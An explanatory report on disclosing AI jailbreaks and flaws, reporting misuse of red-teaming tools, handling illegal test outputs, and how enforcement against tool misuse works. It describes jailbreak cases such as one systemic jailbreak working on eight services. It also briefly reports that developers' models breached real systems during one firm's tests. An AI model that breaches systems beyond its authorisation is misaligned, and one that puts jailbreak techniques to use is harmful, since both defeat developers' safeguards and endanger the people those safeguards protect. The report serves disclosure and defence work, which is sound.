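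One event can require several reports. If the security firm's attack produces a nude image of the newsreader, the firm should tell the newsreader what happened and tell the generator's developer that the filter failed, without sending the picture. If a stranger produces such an image with a public red-teaming tool, whoever notices should also tell the tool's maker.

| What happened | Who should hear | Deadline | What to leave out |
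|---|---|---|---|
| The target has a flaw | Its developer, and a coordinator if other developers' models share the flaw | Within a few days of confirming it; publication often 60 to 90 days later | Real people's data and surplus harmful outputs; also working prompts, in the public version |
| Somebody misused the tool | The tool maker, and any site hosting the results | As soon as possible | Copies of a victim's picture |
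| A test found or made an illegal image | In the US, the national hotline; in the UK, the hotline or the police | The same day, with a lawyer's help if the operator made the image | The image, unless the authority asks for it through its own channel |
| A test harmed a person | That person, the client and sometimes a data regulator | At once; 72 hours for the regulator in the EU and UK | Other people's data |

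The 72-hour limit is law. The others are common practice or suggestions.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI poorly

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a date they have agreed on. This practice developed in computer security over about three decades. It works best when one company makes the faulty product, can reproduce the fault and can send every customer a patch. AI models often meet none of these conditions.

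One jailbreak may work on many companies' models. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with almost identical wording. The center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, notified five developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Of the seven companies in its list of responses, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, in which it called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability.

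Companies that share a problem may not disclose it together. Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considered this a single issue, but that the four companies disclosed it separately over seven weeks.

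A fix may also be partial. A filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak can miss a paraphrase, and the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of outside text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%, the developer might reasonably close the report, but an attacker who tries 20 times will still succeed once on average.

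According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher claims that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked "resolved" still worked on Claude, with the same prompts, days before the company's stock market launch. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his reports. The jailbreak has the same name as the one that affected eight services in 2025. This is one person's account at second hand, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. But it shows why a tester should repeat an attack after a developer announces a fix, if the permission to test still covers that.

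With open-weight models, the developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. Waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw gives the developer time to prepare the new version and warn the companies it knows are using the old one, but it doesn't protect anyone who keeps running the old one.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from other flaws. Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if attackers could use it to do concrete harm and a specific technical fix is feasible, which includes the most severe jailbreaks. It normally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to extend and the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers whose models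 could have the same flaw.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot flattering or manipulating its users. This makes sense, because delaying publication is only useful if the developer can use the time. Parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager would be better off knowing at once that it manipulates people, and criminals gain little from finding out.

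### The 2025 proposals and what followed

The main plan for a better system is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), whose authors come from software security, machine learning, law and policy. They made three proposals:

- **Standard reports:** Testers should describe flaws in a common format and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- **Broader programmes:** Developers should accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not just conventional security holes, and protect those who report them from legal action.
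- **Shared infrastructure:** A coordinating body should pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses tags to illustrate how the shared infrastructure could work. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form, described in *FLARE-AI*, after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The existing forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

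FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are required, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases.

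Developers told the team that they need the model's version as well as its name to reproduce a flaw. They also need to know how the tester reached the model (such as through a website, a direct connection or another company's product) and the location, because local laws differ. Testers can include these details whichever report form they use.

FLARE-AI is a sensible way to avoid filling in eight forms about one jailbreak. But its makers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and developers that ignore reports now may still ignore well-formatted ones.

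The US government had no settled process for jailbreak reports in June 2026, when officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether, though it has since returned. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" backed only by "verbal evidence". A written report with enough detail for others to reproduce the jailbreak might have settled at least part of the disagreement.

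CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that the National Security Agency and the government's AI testing center receive such reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and judge their severity. The two bodies would also authorise public disclosure. Trying attacks on several companies' models would be very useful, but independent testers should be wary of needing the government's permission to publish, especially about a product the government uses.

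### Which developers accept jailbreak reports?

Most AI companies don't invite jailbreak reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed AI flaws, 27% covered jailbreaks, while 90% covered extracting a copy of the model. Extraction may be covered more often because it looks more like a conventional security failure.

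Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do accept reports, but on very different terms.

| Route | Jailbreaks accepted | Maximum payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's feedback button | Any | None | No agreement to sign |
| Google's AI bounty | None | $30,000 with bonuses, for other flaws | Programme rules |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | None as a rule | $7,500, for other flaws | Programme rules |
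| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Universal ones that defeat its biology safeguards | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's private safety bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement; silence even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public channels | Any, by email; separate routes for biology and cyberattacks | None advertised | None advertised |

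A "universal" jailbreak works on many different harmful requests instead of just one.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty but still wants to hear about them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that Google wants those reports sent through the feedback feature in its products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that Google's bounty covered three of its four categories of prompt attack, which makes the boundary between covered and excluded attacks confusing.

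OpenAI's public bounty mostly covers AI agents that take harmful actions, and it pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI may also accept other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. The private programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July offers a larger reward, but testers have to apply with their name, affiliation and experience.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has the strictest confidentiality terms. Participants can't reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix, while Anthropic can keep and publish their submissions indefinitely. Secrecy is easy to defend while a biological jailbreak still works, but it is harder to justify indefinitely after a fix, when other developers could learn from the flaw.

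Testers who want to stay free to publish can use a public channel, after reading its terms. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues by email. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for reporting universal jailbreaks about biological threats, and the company takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne.

The big rewards are for finding catastrophic risks, so a tester who discovers that an image generator will make a fake nude image of a colleague wouldn't qualify for either private bounty, though that flaw may already be hurting people. An invitation to report jailbreaks isn't permission to look for them, so the tester needs to check the developer's terms before starting.

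### Does early publication force repairs?

One argument for publishing early is that developers can ignore a private email for months, but not news coverage. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite research on conventional software which found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. Publication also warns users, who can stop relying on a product until it is fixed. Transluce says it wants to preserve developers' incentive to fix flaws, and it may not give advance notice to companies that retaliate against researchers.

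The argument against publishing a jailbreak is that it gives the technique to attackers, possibly before any of the affected developers can block it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a technique the maximum score for "discoverability" if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, so publication can itself make a flaw more severe. Public pressure also can't produce a fix that nobody knows how to make, and Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix.

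Both sides tend to overlook partial publication. On the agreed date, a tester can publish the affected products, the type of harm, when each developer heard about it and how each one responded, but withhold the working prompt. This still embarrasses a company that did nothing. Outsiders can't check the claim without the prompt, so the tester should give it to a coordinator or another trusted tester who can confirm the result. The case for publishing full details after the deadline is stronger for a conventional bug with an easy fix.

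### What California and New York require

State incident-reporting laws apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, not to the people who test them. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

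Under California's law, critical safety incidents are events such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, so an ordinary jailbreak wouldn't count. But a developer may discover an incident through a tester's report, so the report should be clearly dated. The law also provides for a public reporting channel, so testers may report critical incidents to the state but have no duty to do so.

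### Reporting misuse of a tool

A tool maker can't watch every copy of its software, so it depends on other people to report misuse. It should have a contact for this, separate from the one for bugs in the tool. Microsoft's security contact for PyRIT, for example, deals with flaws in PyRIT, so it wouldn't help a woman whose picture someone had run through the tool. At least two people should monitor the inbox, so that reports are still read when one is on holiday.

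The maker should also promise to respond to reports. A small team might reasonably promise to acknowledge each report within two working days, review any report involving an intimate image the day it arrives, and tell the reporter what it decided. It shouldn't promise to stop the misuse, since it often can't.

People who report misuse may be accusing a colleague or their employer. The tool's maker can accept anonymous reports, keep reporters' names from the person they accuse, and promise not to withdraw anyone's access for reporting in good faith. That promise should also cover operators who report their own accidents, so that they have no reason to hide them.

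Someone whose likeness appears in an output needs a way to have it removed. The tool's maker can delete the image from anything it controls, such as a gallery, a shared results database or a discussion page, and ask other hosts to do the same. It should ask for the image's web address rather than a copy, and it shouldn't require proof that the image is fake. Some people will abuse this process to get legitimate material taken down, so the maker should check complaints, but it should hide intimate images first.

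For copies on other websites, the maker can direct her to the 48-hour removal process that platforms must offer in the US and UK, and to StopNCII, a British charity's free service for adults. StopNCII uses her device to create a digital fingerprint of the image and shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, which look for matches. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18.

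### When a test harms a person

A test can harm someone even when nobody misuses the tool, for example if the retailer's chatbot reveals a real customer's address. The tester should phone the retailer's stop contact and describe what kind of data the chatbot revealed and how many people it concerns, but should not put the address itself in an email.

The retailer must then decide whether the law requires it to report a personal data breach. In the EU and the UK, it has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the retailer must also tell the customer without undue delay. In the US, the rules vary by state.

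If the harm comes from an image, as with the newsreader, the firm should tell her what it made, who saw it, whether any copies left its systems and what it has deleted. It should let her decide whether to see the image. She can't ask a platform to look for copies of an image she doesn't know exists, so the firm should tell her even if it is reluctant and its lawyer advises silence.

### Illegal images in the US and the UK

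In the US, anyone can report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports to law enforcement. Independent testers generally have no legal duty to report it, but online service providers must report apparent abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. A tester who tells the developer of a hosted image generator about such an image may therefore trigger the developer's duty to report.

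In the UK, anyone who finds this material online can report its web address to the Internet Watch Foundation, anonymously if they prefer. The foundation works to get the page taken down. If the image exists only on the operator's own computer, there is no page to take down, and the operator needs a solicitor and the police. If a child may be in immediate danger, the first call should be to the emergency services in either country.

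An operator who reports an illegal image that their own test produced may be admitting to a crime, so a company that tests image models should find a suitable lawyer before the first run. The lawyer should also decide whether to delete the image. US law may protect someone who promptly destroys an image they possess by accident, but investigators may want it kept as evidence.

Testers are trained to save evidence, but this is dangerous when the evidence is an indecent image of a child. In England and Wales, courts treat downloading or copying such an image as "making" it, so a screenshot can be a new offence. There is a defence for copies needed to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the tester would have to prove that the copy was necessary. Emailing the image to a colleague also puts copies on mail servers and the colleague's computer, which exposes the colleague to the same legal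 risk. If the image shows a real child, every copy violates that child again.

Instead, the tester should write down the time, the run and output numbers, the model and its version, and any web address. They should stop the tool and pause any automatic backup, which could copy the image.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found guidance on child sexual abuse material in only one. FLARE-AI blocks reports of this material and directs people to the proper authorities, which stops them from uploading something illegal. But the developer still needs to know that its safeguard failed. Child-safety organisations suggested sending the evidence to NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, following the recipient's instructions, and filing a separate report with the flaw-reporting system. The separate report would name the model and the type of failure but contain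 no image or prompt. A tester can also send a report like this directly to the developer, once the lawyer has approved it.

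## How are these rules enforced, and do they work?

Enforcement works best against people who depend on something someone else controls, such as an account or a rented server. Someone who runs a downloaded tool against a downloaded model depends on neither, and usually only the police can stop them. Nobody has published a good measurement of whether usage policies reduce misuse of AI red-teaming tools. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies' policies for their own models, from academic conferences, and from Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool that criminals pirated for years.

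### Closing accounts

A developer can limit or close the account of anyone who breaks its policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions, but very little information about enforcement. In transparency reports from 14 developers, ten gave some general details of how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google reported that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy.

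A long list of banned uses doesn't mean that a developer enforces them strictly. Developers that released their models' weights banned 24.5 kinds of use on average, compared with 20 for developers that kept theirs private, even though developers can't easily see what people do with a downloaded model. Klyman suggests that extra bans may be less of a burden for a developer that can't enforce them anyway.

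Enforcement gets harder when one company sells access to another's model. Amazon's cloud service offered models from several developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions. To enforce every policy, Amazon would have needed different filters for different models, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built them.

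Some developers have published more since 2024. Anthropic gives totals for banned accounts and appeals, and OpenAI describes cases of misuse it has stopped. xAI gave unusually specific figures in a July 2026 lawsuit. It said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026).

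These figures show that xAI acts against some users, but not how many it misses or how many it suspends by mistake. Police made one arrest for roughly every 300 reports, but that isn't a success rate, because several reports can concern the same person and police may still be investigating others. The company also had a reason to look strict, since it was under intense scrutiny over Grok's sexualised images.

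A suspended user can often open another account or switch to a different product. Honest testers find this harder, because they tend to use their real names and their employers' payment cards. Good intentions don't prevent a suspension, as researchers who lost accounts at Midjourney and elsewhere found.

### Removing or gating projects

Hugging Face and GitHub, where programmers share code, can remove a project. GitHub allows tools useful to both security researchers and criminals, but forbids content that directly supports an ongoing attack. It adopted this rule in 2021, after taking down a researcher's working exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Criminals were already attacking unpatched Exchange servers. Critics pointed out that Microsoft owns GitHub, and that defenders could have used the exploit to test their servers.

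Under GitHub's rule, a general tool like garak could probably stay on the site even if some of its users were criminals. That seems right for a scanner with many honest users, but it means GitHub won't enforce a tool maker's usage policy.

Hugging Face also lets a project's owner require users to share their contact details and accept terms before downloading anything. The owner can review each request by hand. This helps a careful researcher, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to spread abusive models.

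Material removed from one site may reappear on another. When CivitAI banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. According to Klyman, Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their policies across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions. There is no good count of how many AI attack tools either site has removed.

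### Reviewing research

A university ethics board can stop a harmful study before it starts, but in the US these boards mainly review research on people. If a study only sends prompts to a model, the board may decide it has nothing to review.

In a similar case, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, without their consent, to see if they would accept it. The university's board decided the study wasn't research on people, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper for 2021. The researchers withdrew it after an outcry from Linux developers. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics at conferences, and nine brought up this case.

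Three of the four leading security conferences now have an ethics committee. If a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question the authors. The committee can only recommend a decision to the conference's chairs. By this stage the researchers have usually finished the work, so rejecting the paper can't protect anyone they have already harmed, but it may discourage the next team from doing the same.

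The USENIX Security Symposium, another of the four, went further in 2025 and required an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. Over the whole year, the organisers rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules of any kind. The number fell from 245 in the first round to 105 in the second, apparently because authors had learned to include the section.

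That is the biggest count of its kind, but it mostly covers missing paperwork. It doesn't show how many papers the conference rejected because the research itself was harmful, or whether anybody changed an experiment because of the rule. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that too much regulation would lead authors to have a language model write the section.

USENIX has since relaxed the rule. For the 2026 conference, USENIX (2025) threatened to reject papers without review if they lacked an ethics discussion. For the 2027 conference, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) "strongly" encourages one but doesn't require it. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject a paper on those grounds. The change should leave more time for the risky papers, but it relies on reviewers noticing risks that the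 authors haven't mentioned.

Another USENIX rule pushes authors towards releasing their tools. The conference accepts a paper only if the authors publish whatever code and data can be made public. They can withhold material because of "adversarial risk", but they have to explain why. The 2026 rules gave the example of exploits for unfixed flaws. Authors therefore have to justify restricting access to an attack tool, but may not have to justify publishing one unless a reviewer objects.

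### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has authors fill in a checklist about their own paper. Question 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and briefly justify their answer.

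In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) present a way of altering pictures to fool image-recognition models. They answered "not applicable" to question 11, saying their paper "does not pose any such risks". But they acknowledge in their impact statement that somebody could misuse the work to compromise vision systems, and they plan to publish the code.

One paper can't show how often this happens. The answer may also be correct as the question is worded, because Question 11 covers data and models, and an attack program is neither. The makers of a red-teaming tool could therefore honestly skip the checklist's only question about safeguards for dangerous releases.

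Counts of papers rejected for ethical reasons are rare. The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 reported that they sent 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four because of ethical concerns. For nearly all papers, therefore, the only detailed ethical assessment was the authors' own. These figures predate ChatGPT by two years and cover every kind of ethical problem.

### Suing users and toolmakers

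Companies have rarely sued people for misusing AI. Reuters described xAI's July lawsuit as one of the first by an AI company against a user for allegedly generating explicit material. Police had already arrested the defendant, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in February for allegedly sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photos of adults and children to Grok and tried to turn them into sexually explicit images. It is seeking damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok.

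The lawsuit adds little protection for the people in the photos, since it came five months after the arrest. It may do more for xAI, because it presents the user as the wrongdoer. Klyman argues that acceptable use policies shift responsibility from developers to users in the same way. Oregon and Virginia have instead tried to hold the developer responsible. In November, they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that Grok's safeguards were intentionally weak to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

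In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against people who make tools for defeating AI safeguards. Two months later, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, who allegedly belonged to a network that used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services. Microsoft alleges that the network created thousands of abusive images, many of them sexually explicit, and that six people built the tools and another ten used them. The company kept the prompts and images out of its court filings to stop them spreading further, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

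This is probably the closest thing to a lawsuit against a red-teaming tool, but Microsoft's case is much easier because it involves the use of other people's login details, which a tester with their own account and written permission doesn't need. The case also shows how hard it is to sue people abroad. A court in Virginia can order an American company to hand over a website, but has little power over a programmer in Iran.

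There is no well-known lawsuit over the use restrictions in a responsible-AI licence. But if the maker of a red-teaming tool sued over the tool's source code, it could cite a 2008 ruling by a US appeals court that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright.

### Charging offenders

Prosecutors can only charge people the police have identified. International Business Times UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026) reports that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases by late September. The victims, including the broadcaster Jess Davies, described unanswered requests to X. Police also had trouble pursuing anonymous or overseas users.

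The Grok cases should have been among the easier ones to investigate, because Grok created the images on a company's servers, for people with accounts, and often posted them in public. Someone who makes the same picture at home with open-source software may leave no trace outside their own computer.

The 244 arrests that xAI claims show the police can act when they get good information. But those arrests followed reports to NCMEC, and no similar system exists for fake nude images of adults. In those cases, police depend much more on victims finding the images and platforms answering questions about them. The UK's offence of supplying an intimate-image generator has been in force only since June, so it is too new to have a useful record.

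### How Fortra and the police fought pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, imitates a criminal's attack on a computer network so that an organisation can test its defences. Fortra, the security company that bought it in 2020, vets customers before selling them a licence. Criminals still obtained it by downloading pirated versions from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

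Microsoft reports that attackers used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service in 2021, and had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. In two years, criminals used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. Vetting may have stopped some criminals from buying the tool, but they could still get it illegally.

In 2023, Fortra and Microsoft went to court together with Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare companies use to share information about security threats. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reports that the court let them seize internet domains that criminals were using with Cobalt Strike. Police were also investigating, and in July 2024 an operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and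 took down 593 of them.

Fortra's *Update stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*, published in March 2025, reports that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. They had also cut the average time from detection to takedown of a malicious site to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide.

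This is the best evidence that enforcement can reduce misuse of an attack tool, but it comes from Fortra, the company that sells the tool. Fortra doesn't give the number of copies at the start or the end, or explain how it counted them. The number observed would also fall if criminals got better at hiding their copies.

Some criminals switched tools. By 2022, Microsoft was already tracking attackers who used Sliver, a free open-source alternative to Cobalt Strike. An 80% fall in pirated copies therefore doesn't mean that attacks, which matter much more to a hospital, also fell by 80%.

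### Would this work for free AI tools?

Investigators had advantages with Cobalt Strike that they wouldn't have with garak or PyRIT. Criminals who use Cobalt Strike control infected computers through a server on the internet, which investigators can look for and a hosting company can shut down. Someone attacking an image model on a home computer doesn't need such a server.

A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike is also unlawful whatever its owner does with it. Anyone may have a copy of garak, so there are no unauthorised copies to count or seize, and an investigator would have to prove what each user did. Fortra also had help from Microsoft's lawyers and police in seven countries, who had good reason to help because ransomware was shutting down hospitals. A few volunteers who maintain a free tool are unlikely to get similar help.

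Some of the approach does carry over. A group that sells access to hijacked AI services, as Microsoft alleges in its Virginia case, needs websites and servers, and a court can order their seizure. The maker of a free tool can, like Fortra, keep sending takedown notices until a host responds. But those notices would have to rely on the host's own rules or the law, because the tool's licence probably allows the copy being hosted.

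Makers who restrict access to a new AI tool should also expect some abusers to switch to another tool, as the Sliver users did. Garak and PyRIT are already free, so an abuser who fails one company's vetting can use those instead. Restricting a tool makes most sense when it can do something that the free ones can't.

### Which rules stop abusers, and which burden honest users?

| Means of enforcement | Effect on a determined abuser | Effect on an honest user | Best measurement |
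|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | A delay, unless no other product will do | Possible loss of access during legitimate work | xAI's totals, with no error rate |
| Removal from a platform | Loss of the easiest copy to find | Possible loss of a useful tool | None for AI attack tools |
| Conference review | None, unless they want to publish | Guidance, at the cost of some paperwork | Rejections at USENIX, mostly for missing sections |
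| Lawsuits and seizures | Serious, if their servers or money are within reach | Little, if the terms are clear | Fortra's 80% fall in pirated copies |
| Criminal charges | Severe, if the police can identify them | Fear of testing for illegal images | At least 244 arrests, according to xAI |

Of these, only seizures and arrests have much of a record of working against people who will open a second account or steal a licensed tool. Both are slow and expensive, and neither depends on a tool maker's usage policy.

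Written rules probably help most with people who never meant any harm. A rule could, for example, prompt a tester to ask for permission when they hadn't thought of it. Klyman argues that most users have no interest in producing banned content, and that companies are likely to follow the terms even of models they run themselves, to avoid legal trouble. This argument is plausible but isn't based on measurement.

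Account suspensions seem to burden honest testers most, because a researcher is more likely than a criminal to stop work after a ban. Nobody can tell whether the protection justifies this burden without figures on how many good-faith researchers have their accounts suspended. USENIX's ethics section was a smaller burden, though an author who forgot it in 2025 could lose months.

To find out whether a rule works, someone would have to compare misuse before and after its introduction, or between similar tools with different rules. Fontana and colleagues found this hard with Grok, even though the evidence was public. The maker of a downloaded tool can't see how people use it, so a lack of complaints about PyRIT or garak doesn't show that everyone is using them responsibly.
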